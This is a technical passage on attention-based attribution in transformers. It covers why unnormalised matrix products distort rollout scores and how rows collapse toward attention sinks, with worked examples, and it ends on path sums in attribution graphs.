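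Equal row sums preserve the ranking within a row, but they don't keep the scale constant. Over 32 layers, a common row sum of 1.2 multiplies every entry by $1.2^{32}$, about 342, while one of 0.8 multiplies it by about 0.0008.

Two sources for the same receiver can still be compared, because both entries have the same factor, but comparisons between texts or depths fail. If the product's row sums are 340 for one text and 0.0008 for another, a token with a 10% share scores 34 in the first and 0.00008 in the second. An average over both texts would almost entirely reflect the first, and any fixed cut-off between the two scores would remove the token from the second. If each layer's rows sum to 1.2, a token whose share stays constant would seem to become 18 times more influential between layers 16 and 32.

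The product's entries can also exceed the largest value a number format can store, which is 65,504 in the common 16-bit half-precision format. Under a causal mask, the first token's row has a single nonzero entry, and with factors of $I + \bar A$ this entry reaches $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ at layer 16.

*GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for models that take both images and text, adds up contributions layer by layer on the grounds that the full matrix product is prone to numerical instability. But its attention matrices are row-normalised, so the row totals of their product can't grow or shrink, and the concern applies better to unnormalised matrices.

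Scores can also shrink to almost nothing. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods on image transformers and found what they call vanishing attributions. When they composed ALTI's scores by rollout, the maps for ViT Base were almost entirely zero and did worse than a random ranking, though the same method was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. They attribute the problem to multiplying small numbers and, for ALTI, to its clipping at zero.

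That explanation is incomplete, because their formula for rollout includes row normalisation, and a normalised row always sums to 1. Two mechanisms could account for the empty maps. First, ALTI sometimes gives every source in a row a score of zero. If two sources deliver (3, −2) and (−2, 3), the output is (1, 1), at L1 distance 2 from zero and 5 from each vector, so both sources score zero. Such a row can't be normalised, and code that leaves it at zero loses the credit. Alternatively, nearly all the credit may have stayed with the classification token. Its row would still sum to 1, but the image patches would receive almost none of that total.

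### What makes row sums unequal

Raw attention weights have equal row sums, and most attempts to improve on them destroy that property.

| Step | Example | Positions that gain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Using vector lengths | rows that sum to 20 and 4, as in the running example | those with long states |
| Weighting by gradients | in a classifier's last layer, only the classification token's row has gradients other than zero | those whose attention affects the chosen output |
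| Thresholding | with a cut-off of 0.1, one weight of 1 survives, and twenty weights of 0.05 all disappear | those with concentrated attention |
| Taking the maximum over heads | heads with (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (1, 1), which sums to 2 | those whose heads disagree |
| Deleting special tokens | a row that gives 0.9 to the separator sums to 0.1 afterwards | those that attend little to special tokens |

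The effect can be large even in one layer. With 12 heads, taking the maximum across heads gives row sums from 1, when all heads have the same attention weights, to 12, when each head attends only to a different token. A position with a row sum of 12 could then count twelve times as much in the layer above as one with a row sum of 1, regardless of how much the upper layer drew from either position.

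### Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted rules

The best-known rules that multiply matrices with unequal rows come from Chefer and colleagues. The one in their 2020 paper replaces each layer's attention matrix with

$$I + \frac1H\sum_r \big(\nabla A^{r} \odot \rho^{r}\big)^+.$$

Here $\nabla A^{r}$ is the gradient of the explained class's score with respect to head $r$'s attention weights, and the plus sign means negative entries become zero. The matrix $\rho^{r}$ holds the relevance of each attention weight, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit from the output back through the network one operation at a time.

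The paper normalises relevance so that the total across each layer equals 1. This prevents the very large credits of opposite sign that arise when the old state and the attention output nearly cancel. However, it does not divide the rows of the matrices it multiplies by their sums, so each row still sums to 1 plus the receiver's gradient-weighted relevance.

The second rule is simpler. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use the attention weights themselves in place of the relevances. With $G$ for the resulting matrix of a layer, they start from $R = I$ and apply

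$$R \leftarrow R + GR, \qquad G = \frac1H\sum_r \big(\nabla A^{r} \odot A^{r}\big)^+.$$

The update $R + GR$ equals $(I+G)R$, so the result is again a product of matrices of the form $I + G$. In a model with only self-attention, the rule contains no row normalisation.

Chefer and colleagues do normalise $R$ in models where text tokens and image regions attend to each other. Before each such attention step, they subtract the identity matrix from $R$, divide each row of the result by its sum and add the identity back. Each row then sums to 2, half from the token itself and half from its context. They say they do this because gradients make the context part too small. Equal row sums also prevent the reweighting at that step, an effect the paper doesn't discuss.

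The researchers ran an ablation to test this normalisation. On 5,000 photographs, they turned their maps for the object detector DETR into outlines of the detected objects. Average precision was 13.1 with normalisation and 11.7 without. The results were mixed for LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. When they removed the least relevant image regions first, the area under the accuracy curve was 63.2 with normalisation and 62.5 without, where higher is better. When they removed the most relevant regions first, the area was 51.1 with normalisation and 50.6 without, where lower is better, so the unnormalised version did better. The normalisation equalises the rows and also raises the context's share to a half, so the ablation can't separate the two effects. Keeping only the new term $GR$ at each update, without the old $R$, did far more harm, reducing DETR's average precision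 to 0.1.

Both rules also depend on the scale of the model's output, because the gradient-weighted entries scale with it and the identity matrix doesn't. If a typical entry of $G$ is 0.02, a path with one attention step has a strength of 0.02, and a path with two has 0.0004, a fiftieth as much. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but it raises the entries to 0.2, so two-step paths have a fifth of the strength of one-step paths. When the entries are small, the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' matrices. The reweighting by row sums is then mild, but indirect paths contribute little.

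The identity matrix also prevents the scores from vanishing, since every row of $I + G$ sums to at least 1. Mehri and colleagues found no vanishing attributions with the 2021 rule on any model they tested.

In practice, both rules outperformed rollout when Chefer and colleagues removed patches from the input images of the classifier ViT-Base, starting with the most relevant. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 17.0 for the first rule, 17.3 for the second and 20.1 for rollout. Gradients probably explain much of this advantage, because they make the scores specific to one class, whereas rollout gives the same map for every class. The comparison included no version of either rule with equal row sums, so it doesn't show whether the missing normalisation helps or hurts.

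Later variants do normalise, but in different orders. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adds the identity to the gradient-weighted matrix and then divides each row by its sum, to stabilise products over many layers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, divide first and then mix the result with the old state, using a residual share that they estimate from gradients for each layer. The order matters a great deal when the gradients are small. If c's gradient-weighted row is (0.015, 0.005, 0), adding the identity and then dividing leaves c with 98% of the credit. Dividing first and then mixing half and half gives (0.375, 0.125, 0.5). Dividing first would give the same result for a row of (0.00015, 0.00005, 0), even though attention at c would then have almost no effect on the output.

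*Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) applies the 2021 rule to a model for sepsis treatment and normalises by the receptive field of attention, because the causal mask directs more attention to early tokens. This corrects for token position but does not correct for unequal gradients.

### Whether normalising discards real magnitude

The last example supports the objection that dividing a row by its sum discards the information in that sum. For this reason, Huang and colleagues leave the gradient-weighted matrix unnormalised in one of their formulas, where they take its size to reflect how much a layer matters for the decision.

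For scores that include the value vectors, however, multiplying raw matrices counts size twice. Take a model without layer normalisation, in which the states at a and b have lengths 4 and 20. A receiver gives each an attention weight of 0.5, and the value and output matrices pass the states on unchanged. The receiver gets vectors of length 2 and 10, so b's score is already five times a's. Multiplying these scores by the row sums from the layer below, 4 and 20, gives 8 and 200, a ratio of 25. The ratio is squared because each score already includes the state's length, and the row sum multiplies it by that length again. The disparity grows with every further layer that adds to the difference.

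The raw product is wrong for another reason in most current models, which normalise each state before attention and so remove the difference between 4 and 20. In this example, a and b would then deliver vectors of equal length, but the raw product would still weight b five times as heavily as a.

The information in a row sum has two better uses. The residual share, which an analyst can measure before dividing the row, should capture how much a layer changed a receiver. The layer's importance for the output can enter once, as a weight on that layer's contribution to a sum. The formula that Huang and colleagues leave unnormalised does this by adding one term per layer, each with a single raw matrix between two relevance maps built from normalised rows. ALTI-Logit has the same structure, with raw logit amounts at the top and shares below.

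Mehri and colleagues also keep magnitudes when they sum the maps obtained by starting the attribution at different layers. Some earlier work rescales such maps so that each layer counts more equally, but Mehri and colleagues reject this for image transformers, where early layers produce noisy maps.

A recent method goes against this advice and performs well. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses scores based on value vectors, divides the whole matrix by its largest entry and sums the strengths of paths of every length. Its paths run between tokens of the text rather than between layers, but the arithmetic is the same, and receivers keep their unequal totals. On six benchmarks for models that reason about images, the method ranked tokens better than seven others, including rollout. The main ablation removes three other components, so it does not test row normalisation.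 The divisor also affects the relative strength of paths of different lengths. If one unusual score doubles the largest entry, one-step paths elsewhere lose half their strength and two-step paths lose three quarters.

### Exact linear maps

The objection does hold when the entries are exact coefficients. Suppose the two tables of the running example describe a model whose states are single numbers and whose layers are purely linear. After layer 2, c's state is then

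$$12x_a + 20x_b + 4x_c,$$

where $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the inputs. If all three inputs equal 1, token b supplies 20 of the 36, and the raw product is right. Row-normalising the coefficients would give token a the lead, which is wrong for this model.

Normalising coefficients causes errors because a coefficient is the effect per unit of the source's state, so the size of that state still has to enter the calculation. Multiplying raw amounts, such as vector lengths, also causes errors because an amount already includes the size. Amounts can be normalised at every layer, even in the linear model. In layer 2, position a delivers 2 × 4 = 8, position b delivers 1 × 20 = 20 and position c delivers 2 × 4 = 8, which gives shares of 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22. Multiplying these by the first-layer shares gives (0.33, 0.56, 0.11), the same as the raw product of the coefficients.

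Sarpong and Commey mention a known case of this agreement. In ReLU networks without bias terms, a standard form of LRP gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, even though LRP divides relevance among the inputs at every step and the gradient is a raw product of coefficients.

Conserving the total doesn't make the shares accurate, though. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, used integrated gradients to score two parts of a BERT layer separately, the attention and everything after it. They normalised both sets of scores and multiplied them, and the composed scores for each receiver again summed to 1. They then compared these with scores computed for the layer as a whole on 1,700 sentences. The average L2 distance was 0.21 at best with one choice of baseline and 0.77 with another. (Two rows that give all their credit to different tokens are 1.41 apart. The two averages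 can't be ranked against each other, because the reference scores change with the baseline.)

Some exact maps can't be row-normalised at all. *DeltaTrace* (2026) derives one for the softmax. If the scores that enter a softmax change by $\Delta z$ and its outputs change from $p$ to $q$, then

$$q_i - p_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,\Delta z_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \lambda_i\Big(\delta_{ij} - \frac{\lambda_j}{\Lambda}\Big), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{q_i - p_i}{\ln(q_i/p_i)}.$$

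Here $\Lambda$ is the sum of all the $\lambda_i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Where an output doesn't change, $\lambda_i$ is that output. The formula is exact for changes of any finite size. Row $i$ of the matrix $M$ sums to $\lambda_i(1 - \Lambda/\Lambda) = 0$, as it must, because adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged.

If raising the first of two scores by 1.386 moves the outputs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the matrix has rows (0.216, −0.216) and (−0.216, 0.216). Multiplying the first row by the change in the scores gives 0.216 × 1.386 = 0.3, the actual change in the first output. That row sums to zero, so it can't be divided by its sum. Dividing it by the sum of its absolute values gives (0.5, −0.5) and a predicted change of 0.69.

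## Distortions that remain after normalisation

Dividing each row by its sum keeps the total credit constant, but the rows of the product still become more alike as an analyst multiplies more layers. Eventually, every receiver seems to draw on the same sources in the same proportions. In a model with a causal mask, nearly all of the credit goes to the first token.

### Why the rows grow alike

Each row of a product is a weighted average of the rows of the matrix below it. Row c of the running example's product, for instance, is

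$$0.4\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.2\,(0.1, 0.9, 0) + 0.4\,(0.25, 0.25, 0.5) = (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).$$

Rows a and b are averages of the same three rows, with different weights. Two such averages are never further apart than the two most distant rows they combine, and they are usually closer. Each further layer averages the resulting rows again.

The Dobrushin coefficient, which the mathematician R. L. Dobrushin introduced in 1956 for random walks whose rules change from step to step, measures how different the rows of a row-stochastic matrix $P$ still are:

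$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \lVert P_i - P_k \rVert_1 = 1 - \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min(P_{ij}, P_{kj}).$$

The sum in the second form is the overlap of two rows, which is the credit that both rows assign to the same sources. A coefficient of 0 means that all rows are identical, and a coefficient of 1 means that at least one pair of receivers has no source in common.

In the first layer of the running example, rows a and b are furthest apart. They differ by 0.9 in two entries, so the coefficient is 0.9. In the second layer, rows a and c give 0.6. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients,

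$$\kappa(MN) \le \kappa(M)\,\kappa(N),$$

which gives a bound of 0.54 here. The actual coefficient of the product is 0.48.

The bound holds because credit that two receivers share cancels when their product rows are subtracted. In layer 2, receiver a puts all its credit on position a, while receiver c puts 0.4 on a, 0.2 on b and 0.4 on c. The 0.4 they share on a adds the same amount to both product rows, so the rows differ by 0.2 times the difference between first-layer rows a and b, plus 0.4 times the difference between first-layer rows a and c. On the halved scale, row a is 0.9 from row b and 0.75 from row c, so the product rows are 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.48 apart. The bound is higher because it uses 0.9 for both distances. This overestimate can recur at every layer, so the coefficient of a deep product may be far below its bound.

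Biccari and colleagues use the coefficient $\kappa$ to bound how far the rows of a matrix are from their average. Let $v$ be the average of the $n$ rows, so that each entry of $v$ is a column sum divided by $n$. The largest L1 distance between any row and $v$ is between $\kappa$ and $2\frac{n-1}{n}\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to $v$, so the matrix is close to a rank-one matrix whose rows are all identical. In the running example, $v$ is about (0.69, 0.24, 0.07). The row for a is furthest from $v$, at a distance of 0.62, which is within the predicted range of 0.48 to 0.64.

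The theorem doesn't restrict $v$. A matrix that gives every source an equal share has a coefficient of 0, and so does one that gives all the credit to a single source.

### How fast rollout collapses in tabular transformers

Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in their age-prediction transformers, which have one token for each of 72 metabolic and clinical variables. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers, with three runs at each depth, and averaged the rollout matrices over the people in the test set.

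| Layers | Measured coefficient | 0.5 to the power of the number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The last column is the coefficient that rollout would have if all the attention rows within each layer were identical. The receivers would then differ only in the share that each keeps of its old state, which halves at every layer and falls to $0.5^L$ after $L$ layers. The measured values are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large, so the collapse in these models happens at nearly the rate that the half-and-half rule sets.

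The models explained 69–70% of the variance in age at every depth, even though the coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000. Averaging over people also makes the rows look more alike than they are for one person, because the coefficient of an average is at most the average of the coefficients.

Biccari and colleagues compared the common row $v$ in trained and untrained models. Its L1 distance from equal shares was 0.13–0.16 after training and 0.018 before, and neither value changed much with depth. Training made the profile less even, but an L1 distance of 0.15 corresponds to moving only 7 or 8% of the credit. They didn't measure the coefficient of the untrained models, so it's unclear from this experiment whether training speeds up or slows the collapse.

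The gradient-based ranking that agreed only weakly with rollout used SHAP scores, which approximate Shapley values for the model's prediction. That ranking and the ranking by $v$ shared 50% to 78% of their top six variables on average, depending on depth. Over all 72 variables, their rank correlation was close to zero at every depth.

This disagreement could plausibly arise because rollout leaves out the value vectors and MLPs, and because the average row $v$ is so even that tiny differences decide the order of most variables. The similarity of the rows can't explain it, since the models average all the final states before predicting, and an analyst would therefore want $v$ even if the rows had stayed different. SHAP scores are also an approximation, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking is closer to what the model relies on.

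### When the bound for one layer is exact

For a single rollout factor, Biccari and colleagues prove that

$$\kappa\big(\tfrac12(I + A)\big) \le \tfrac12\big(1 + \kappa(A)\big).$$

Rola worked out when the two sides are equal. Take the receivers $i$ and $k$ whose attention rows differ most, or any such pair if several tie. The bound is exact if and only if at least one such pair satisfies

$$A_{ii} \ge A_{ki} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{kk} \ge A_{ik}.$$

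In words, each of the two tokens attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. The residual connection adds credit to each row's own position. If a token already attends to itself more strongly than the other attends to it, this addition widens the gap between the rows. Otherwise, it closes part of the gap.

The bound can be far from the true coefficient. If two tokens attend only to each other, their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). These rows do not overlap, so $\kappa(A)$ and the bound are both 1. Averaging $A$ with the identity matrix makes both rows (0.5, 0.5), so the true coefficient is 0.

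Random matrices satisfy the condition only 24–30% of the time. Rola tested trained models on 512 images or texts each, and a tabular model on 4,000 rows per run. The table gives the percentage of input–layer pairs that satisfy the condition, first among content tokens only (image patches, words or table columns) and then with special tokens included.

| Model | Content tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
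| DINOv2, small | 100 | 91.2 |
| DINOv2, base | 99.9 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2, large | 99.98 | 81.9 |
| DINOv2, base, without registers | 99.95 | 97.4 |
| DeiT-B (image classifier) | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (image classifier) | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.7 | 89.7 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 100 | 96.8 |
| FT-Transformer, house prices, 3 layers | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| FT-Transformer, house prices, 6 layers | 11.3 | 9.8 |
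| FT-Transformer, particle physics, 3 layers | 44.4 | 32.3 |

Special tokens account for almost all the failures in DINOv2, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. These tokens include registers, which are extra learned vectors that some image models process alongside the patches. In the two language models, removing the classification and separator tokens eliminated 713 of 732 failures. The failures probably occur because a special token can receive more attention from another token than from itself. In DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, the failures occur among the image patches, late in the network, and Rola does not explain them.

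Most failures are small, because each is at most about the size of a single attention entry. At the median failure in ViT-B/16, the bound overstated the part of the coefficient that depends on attention by 3.7%. FT-Transformer on house prices has only nine tokens, so its attention entries are larger, and the bound overstated that part by 23–38%.

Even when the bound for each layer is exact, multiplying them gives a loose bound for the whole network. For the three sizes of DINOv2, the product of the layer bounds, averaged over images, was 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, while the averaged rollout had coefficients of 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. A small bound therefore proves that the rollout has collapsed, but it may also have collapsed when the bound is large. Computing the coefficient directly from the final matrix product avoids this problem.

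That coefficient can also mislead, because it depends only on the two most different rows. Rola recomputed it for single layers of DINOv2 (with attention averaged over heads and images), leaving one token at a time out of the comparison. At about half the layers, the most influential token was a register or the classification token, and leaving it out lowered the coefficient by as much as 0.16. At the other layers, no token changed it by more than a few thousandths. A high coefficient may therefore reflect one unusual special token even when the image patches already have similar rows.

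### The first token under a causal mask

Rola left out models that generate text from left to right, because the causal mask changes what the coefficient measures. In these models, the first token can draw only on itself, so its row is (1, 0, …, 0) in every layer and in every product. If all the rows converge to a common row, it must therefore be (1, 0, …, 0).

With such a first row, the coefficient equals 1 minus the smallest entry in the first column, because any two rows overlap by at least that entry and the first row overlaps the row containing it by exactly that much. In the running example, the smallest entries in column a are 0.1 and 0.4 for the two layers and 0.52 for the product, which again gives coefficients of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.48. So under a causal mask, the rows becoming more alike and the first token absorbing the credit are the same process.

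Its speed is easy to derive. Suppose that every later token gives the first token an attention weight of $s$, and that attention has a share $\alpha$ of each new state. Tracing back through one layer moves a fraction $\alpha s$ of the credit to the first position, and none of it can leave again. The credit that lies elsewhere after $L$ layers is

$$(1 - \alpha s)^L.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and the half-and-half rule, that is $0.75^{32} \approx 0.0001$ after 32 layers, so the first token gets 99.99% of the credit for every later token's state. Other values slow the process down:

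| Attention share $\alpha$ | Attention weight on the first token $s$ | Credit elsewhere after 12 layers | After 32 layers | After 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 28% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 54% | 19% | 1.7% |

Credit can build up on the first token even when that token attracts no special attention. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Token 1,000 then gives the first token a weight of only 0.001, but each attention step moves its credit, on average, half the distance to the start of the text. With the half-and-half rule, the credit's average distance from the first token shrinks by a quarter per layer. After 32 layers, that distance is 999 × 0.0001, or about 0.1 positions, so the first token must have about 90% of the credit or more.

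In many language models, the first token is a beginning-of-text marker that is the same in every text. Its states can't depend on later tokens, so at each layer they are also the same for every text. They therefore carry no information about the text's content, and a map that gives them almost all the credit can't explain why the model responded differently to two texts.

### Attention sinks in six language models

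An attention sink is a token that receives much attention regardless of its content. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation. A softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, so when a token has little left to collect from its context, its attention weight goes to tokens that matter little.

They computed rollout for two texts in six models, three without a causal mask (BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base) and three with one (Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama 3.2 3B). In all six, the credit was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker in Llama, and the maps for the two texts were hard to tell apart. The evidence is heat maps rather than measured shares, but for the three models with a mask, this result is expected from the calculation above.

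Without a mask, a sink can also attend to other tokens, so some credit flows back out. If the other tokens give the sink a weight of $s$ and the sink gives them a total weight of $t$, the sink's share of the credit settles at $s/(s+t)$. With $s = 0.5$ and $t = 0.1$, that share is 83%.

Liang and colleagues trace the problem to paths with too many attention steps. At each layer, a path goes through either attention or the residual connection, so they group the paths in rollout by their number of attention steps. For $L$ layers, the paths with $k$ attention steps have a combined weight of $\binom{L}{k}/2^L$. Qwen2-1.5B has 28 layers, so its average path has 14 attention steps, and paths with three or fewer have only 0.0014% of the weight. If attention's share at each layer were 20% instead of 50%, those paths would have 16% of the weight.

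As a remedy, they used the paths with one, two or three attention steps as separate maps and rescaled each map so that every row sums to 1. To test how much the maps depend on the text, they trained a parser to find the word each word grammatically depends on, using only a map as input. The parser attached the following percentages of words correctly.

| Model | Full rollout | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
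|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 50.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 55.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 44.2 | 62.3 | 57.3 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8 | 63.0 | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| BERT-base | 46.2 | 81.3 | 72.9 | 66.4 |

Before training the parser, Liang and colleagues set the extreme values in each row to zero, which removed the strongest sinks from all the maps. The full rollout still did worse than the one-step map, which means that long matrix products also lose information about the text outside the sinks.

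A map that reveals grammar isn't necessarily a good attribution, though. The one-step map is the average of the attention matrices of all layers. It treats a state in layer 20 as the input token at that position, a mistake that multiplying the layers' matrices was meant to correct.

### A collapsed matrix in a working model

Nearly identical rows in the rollout matrix do not show that the model's token states are nearly identical. The states do converge in networks that consist of attention alone, with no residual connections or MLPs, as Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need*. Let $r$ measure how far the token states are from being identical. After one layer, its value is at most a constant times $r^3$. With a constant of 1, a value of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

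A product of fixed matrices converges much more slowly because it lacks the feedback loop in which similar states produce similar attention rows, which then make the next states more similar.

Residual connections break the loop. Dong and colleagues ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models of the time. The states collapsed quickly once the researchers switched the residual connections off, but not in the complete models. (Switching them off also gives the MLPs inputs unlike any from training, so the test can't show how much the MLPs help.)

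Rollout includes the residual connection but still collapses, because it gives the old state less weight than the model does. Rollout halves the old state's weight at every layer, while a model that normalises before attention adds each layer's output to the unscaled old state. After 24 layers, rollout gives the path that stays at one position and skips all attention a weight of $0.5^{24}$, about 0.00000006, although the input embedding is still a full term in the model's final sum.

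In the large DINOv2 model, the averaged rollout has a coefficient of 0.0022, so all image patches seem to draw on the same sources. Yet the model's patch states are good enough to label individual pixels and to estimate depth from a single image, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. Rola concludes that the states differ because of components that rollout omits or weights wrongly, such as the value matrices, the MLPs and the learned residual weights.

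Dong and colleagues also found direct evidence that long paths matter less than rollout assumes. They trained six-layer models to memorise labels for sentences, sort letters and find the outer points of a point cloud, and predicted the answers using paths of one length at a time. Paths with a single attention step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. However, the models were small and the tasks artificial, and a path that predicts nothing by itself may still contribute when combined with others.

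In *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) measured both kinds of collapse in the same networks. They trained transformers on news articles, handwritten digits and photos of cats and dogs. One version used ordinary softmax attention, and the other used the Sinkhorn algorithm to rescale rows and columns in turn until each summed to 1. For each network, they multiplied randomly chosen chains of attention matrices and measured each product's distance from the nearest rank-one matrix.

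| Task | Chains that stayed further from rank one with Sinkhorn (first 8 layers) | Clear advantage for Sinkhorn in the token states |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 98.6% | yes |
| Cats and dogs | 78.8% | no |
| Handwritten digits | 65.5% | no |

On the two image tasks, the matrices kept more of their differences but the states did not. An analyst therefore can't infer how much the states differ from how much the matrices differ, or vice versa, even when comparing two versions of the same architecture.

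Sinkhorn attention wouldn't fix rollout either. When products of doubly stochastic matrices converge, every source ends up with an equal share, which is no more informative than giving everything to a sink. The advantage also disappeared when Lapenna and colleagues multiplied random matrices, so it seems to depend on how the layers of a trained network fit together. Sinkhorn attention also requires training a different model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

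### What the remedies fix

Measuring the residual share slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Lowering attention's share from 50% to 20% leaves 3.4% of the credit outside the first token after 32 layers, instead of 0.01%. The first token's entry also needs correcting, because sinks tend to have short value vectors. If a score based on vector lengths put the first token's contribution to each new state at 1%, then $0.99^{32}$, or 72%, of the credit would remain elsewhere. Scores that include both the value vectors and the residual connection are therefore a better remedy than a corrected $\alpha$ on raw attention weights.

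In a model with a causal mask, removing the first token makes credit build up on the second token instead. In the running example, deleting a and rescaling leaves all of b's credit on b itself, and c's row becomes (1/3, 2/3) in both layers. In the product, c's row gives 56% to b and 44% to c. After ten such layers, c would keep less than 2% of its own credit. Dropping the first token's column only after computing the product leaves the same proportions if all the later tokens give the first token the same share, because both procedures then scale every row by the same factor.

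Removing special tokens works better in models without a causal mask, because the removed attribution does not build up on one of the remaining tokens. Rescaling the remaining weights still exaggerates how much the other tokens contribute to a token that attended mostly to the separator. Adding the deleted weight to the token's own position is safer, but it assumes that the separator contributed almost nothing. A score based on vector lengths does not require that assumption.

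Leaving out layers shortens the product. SkipPLUS, by Mehri and colleagues, skips the first few layers of image transformers, where they found the maps noisy. In a 32-layer language model with the weights used above, composing only the top 8 layers would leave 10% of the credit outside the first token instead of 0.01%. But the credit would then go to the states after layer 24 instead of the input tokens. In BERT, gradient measurements by Brunner and colleagues attributed only about 14% of the state at a position to that position's input token after just six layers.

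An analyst can also replace layers anywhere in the network with the identity matrix, for instance layers where nearly all attention goes to a sink. If those layers barely change the states, the identity matrix is more accurate than their attention matrices. Attention weights alone can't show whether a layer changes the states much, because a head may give 95% of its weight to a sink and still copy a long, important vector with the remaining 5%. The lengths of the delivered vectors give a first indication, and a more direct test is to switch off the layer's attention and check the model's output. Choosing layers because the resulting map looks sensible risks selecting for what the analyst expected to see.

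## Summing paths through attribution graphs and generated reasoning

In rollout, every path takes one step per layer, because the residual connection counts as a step from a token to itself. Some newer methods draw edges directly between two parts of the computation, even when they are many layers apart. Paths then differ in length, so a product with one matrix per layer no longer includes them all.

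*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's computation this way with attribution graphs. The researchers built these graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph explains one next-token prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the input embeddings, the output logits, features and error nodes. The features come from a second network, which the researchers train to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using only about a hundred active features per token position. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as being inside an acronym. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the features do not reproduce.

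A feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so its edges can skip layers. An embedding can also have an edge straight to the output, which covers everything that reaches the output through attention and the residual connections without passing through a feature. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times its effect per unit on the target, so it is an amount rather than a coefficient, and an analyst can normalise it. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the divisors of the normalisation layers fixed, so the edges entering a feature add up to its input.

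### Adding up paths of every length

To find how much each node influences the output, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge weight with its absolute value. They then divide it by the total of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. With receivers in the rows, these shares form a matrix $A$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^k$ adds up the paths from $j$ to $i$ with exactly $k$ steps, so the total influence over paths of every length is

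$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series ends because the graph has no cycles. Every edge runs from an earlier part of the computation to a later one, so no path can visit a node twice. In a graph with $N$ nodes, the longest possible path has $N-1$ steps, and $A^N$ is zero. Multiplying out then gives

$$(I-A)(I + A + \cdots + A^{N-1}) = I - A^N = I,$$

so the sum in the second bracket is the inverse of $I-A$. Subtracting $I$ removes the path of zero steps from each node to itself.

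Suppose the output of a graph gets 0.6 of its attribution from a feature and 0.4 from an embedding. The feature gets 0.75 of its attribution from the same embedding and 0.25 from an error node.

| Paths to the output | From the feature | From the embedding | From the error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two steps | 0 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Total influence | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

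The embedding and the error node have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one of them, and their influences sum to 1. The feature's 0.6 is credit that passes through it to those two nodes, so adding it to their influences would count it twice. The sum of all three, 1.6, is the average number of steps in a path, since 40% of the credit takes one step and 60% takes two.

As in rollout, an analyst can compute this single row by working back from the output, which takes one multiplication per edge and no matrix inversion.

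Multiplying one matrix per layer is a special case of summing over paths. The three-token running example has nine states, three at the input and three after each of the two layers. If each state is a node, every path from an input to a final state has two steps, so only $A^2$ contributes. The row for c is the same as before, (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

### Replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so credit that reaches one can't be traced any further. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with two scores. The replacement score is the embeddings' share of all the influence that ends at embeddings or error nodes, which is 0.85 in the example. The completeness score instead looks at the inputs of each node separately. It takes the share that doesn't come from error nodes and averages it over the nodes, weighting each by its influence on the output. The output has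 a weight of 1 and no error input, and the feature has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.75, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.91.$$

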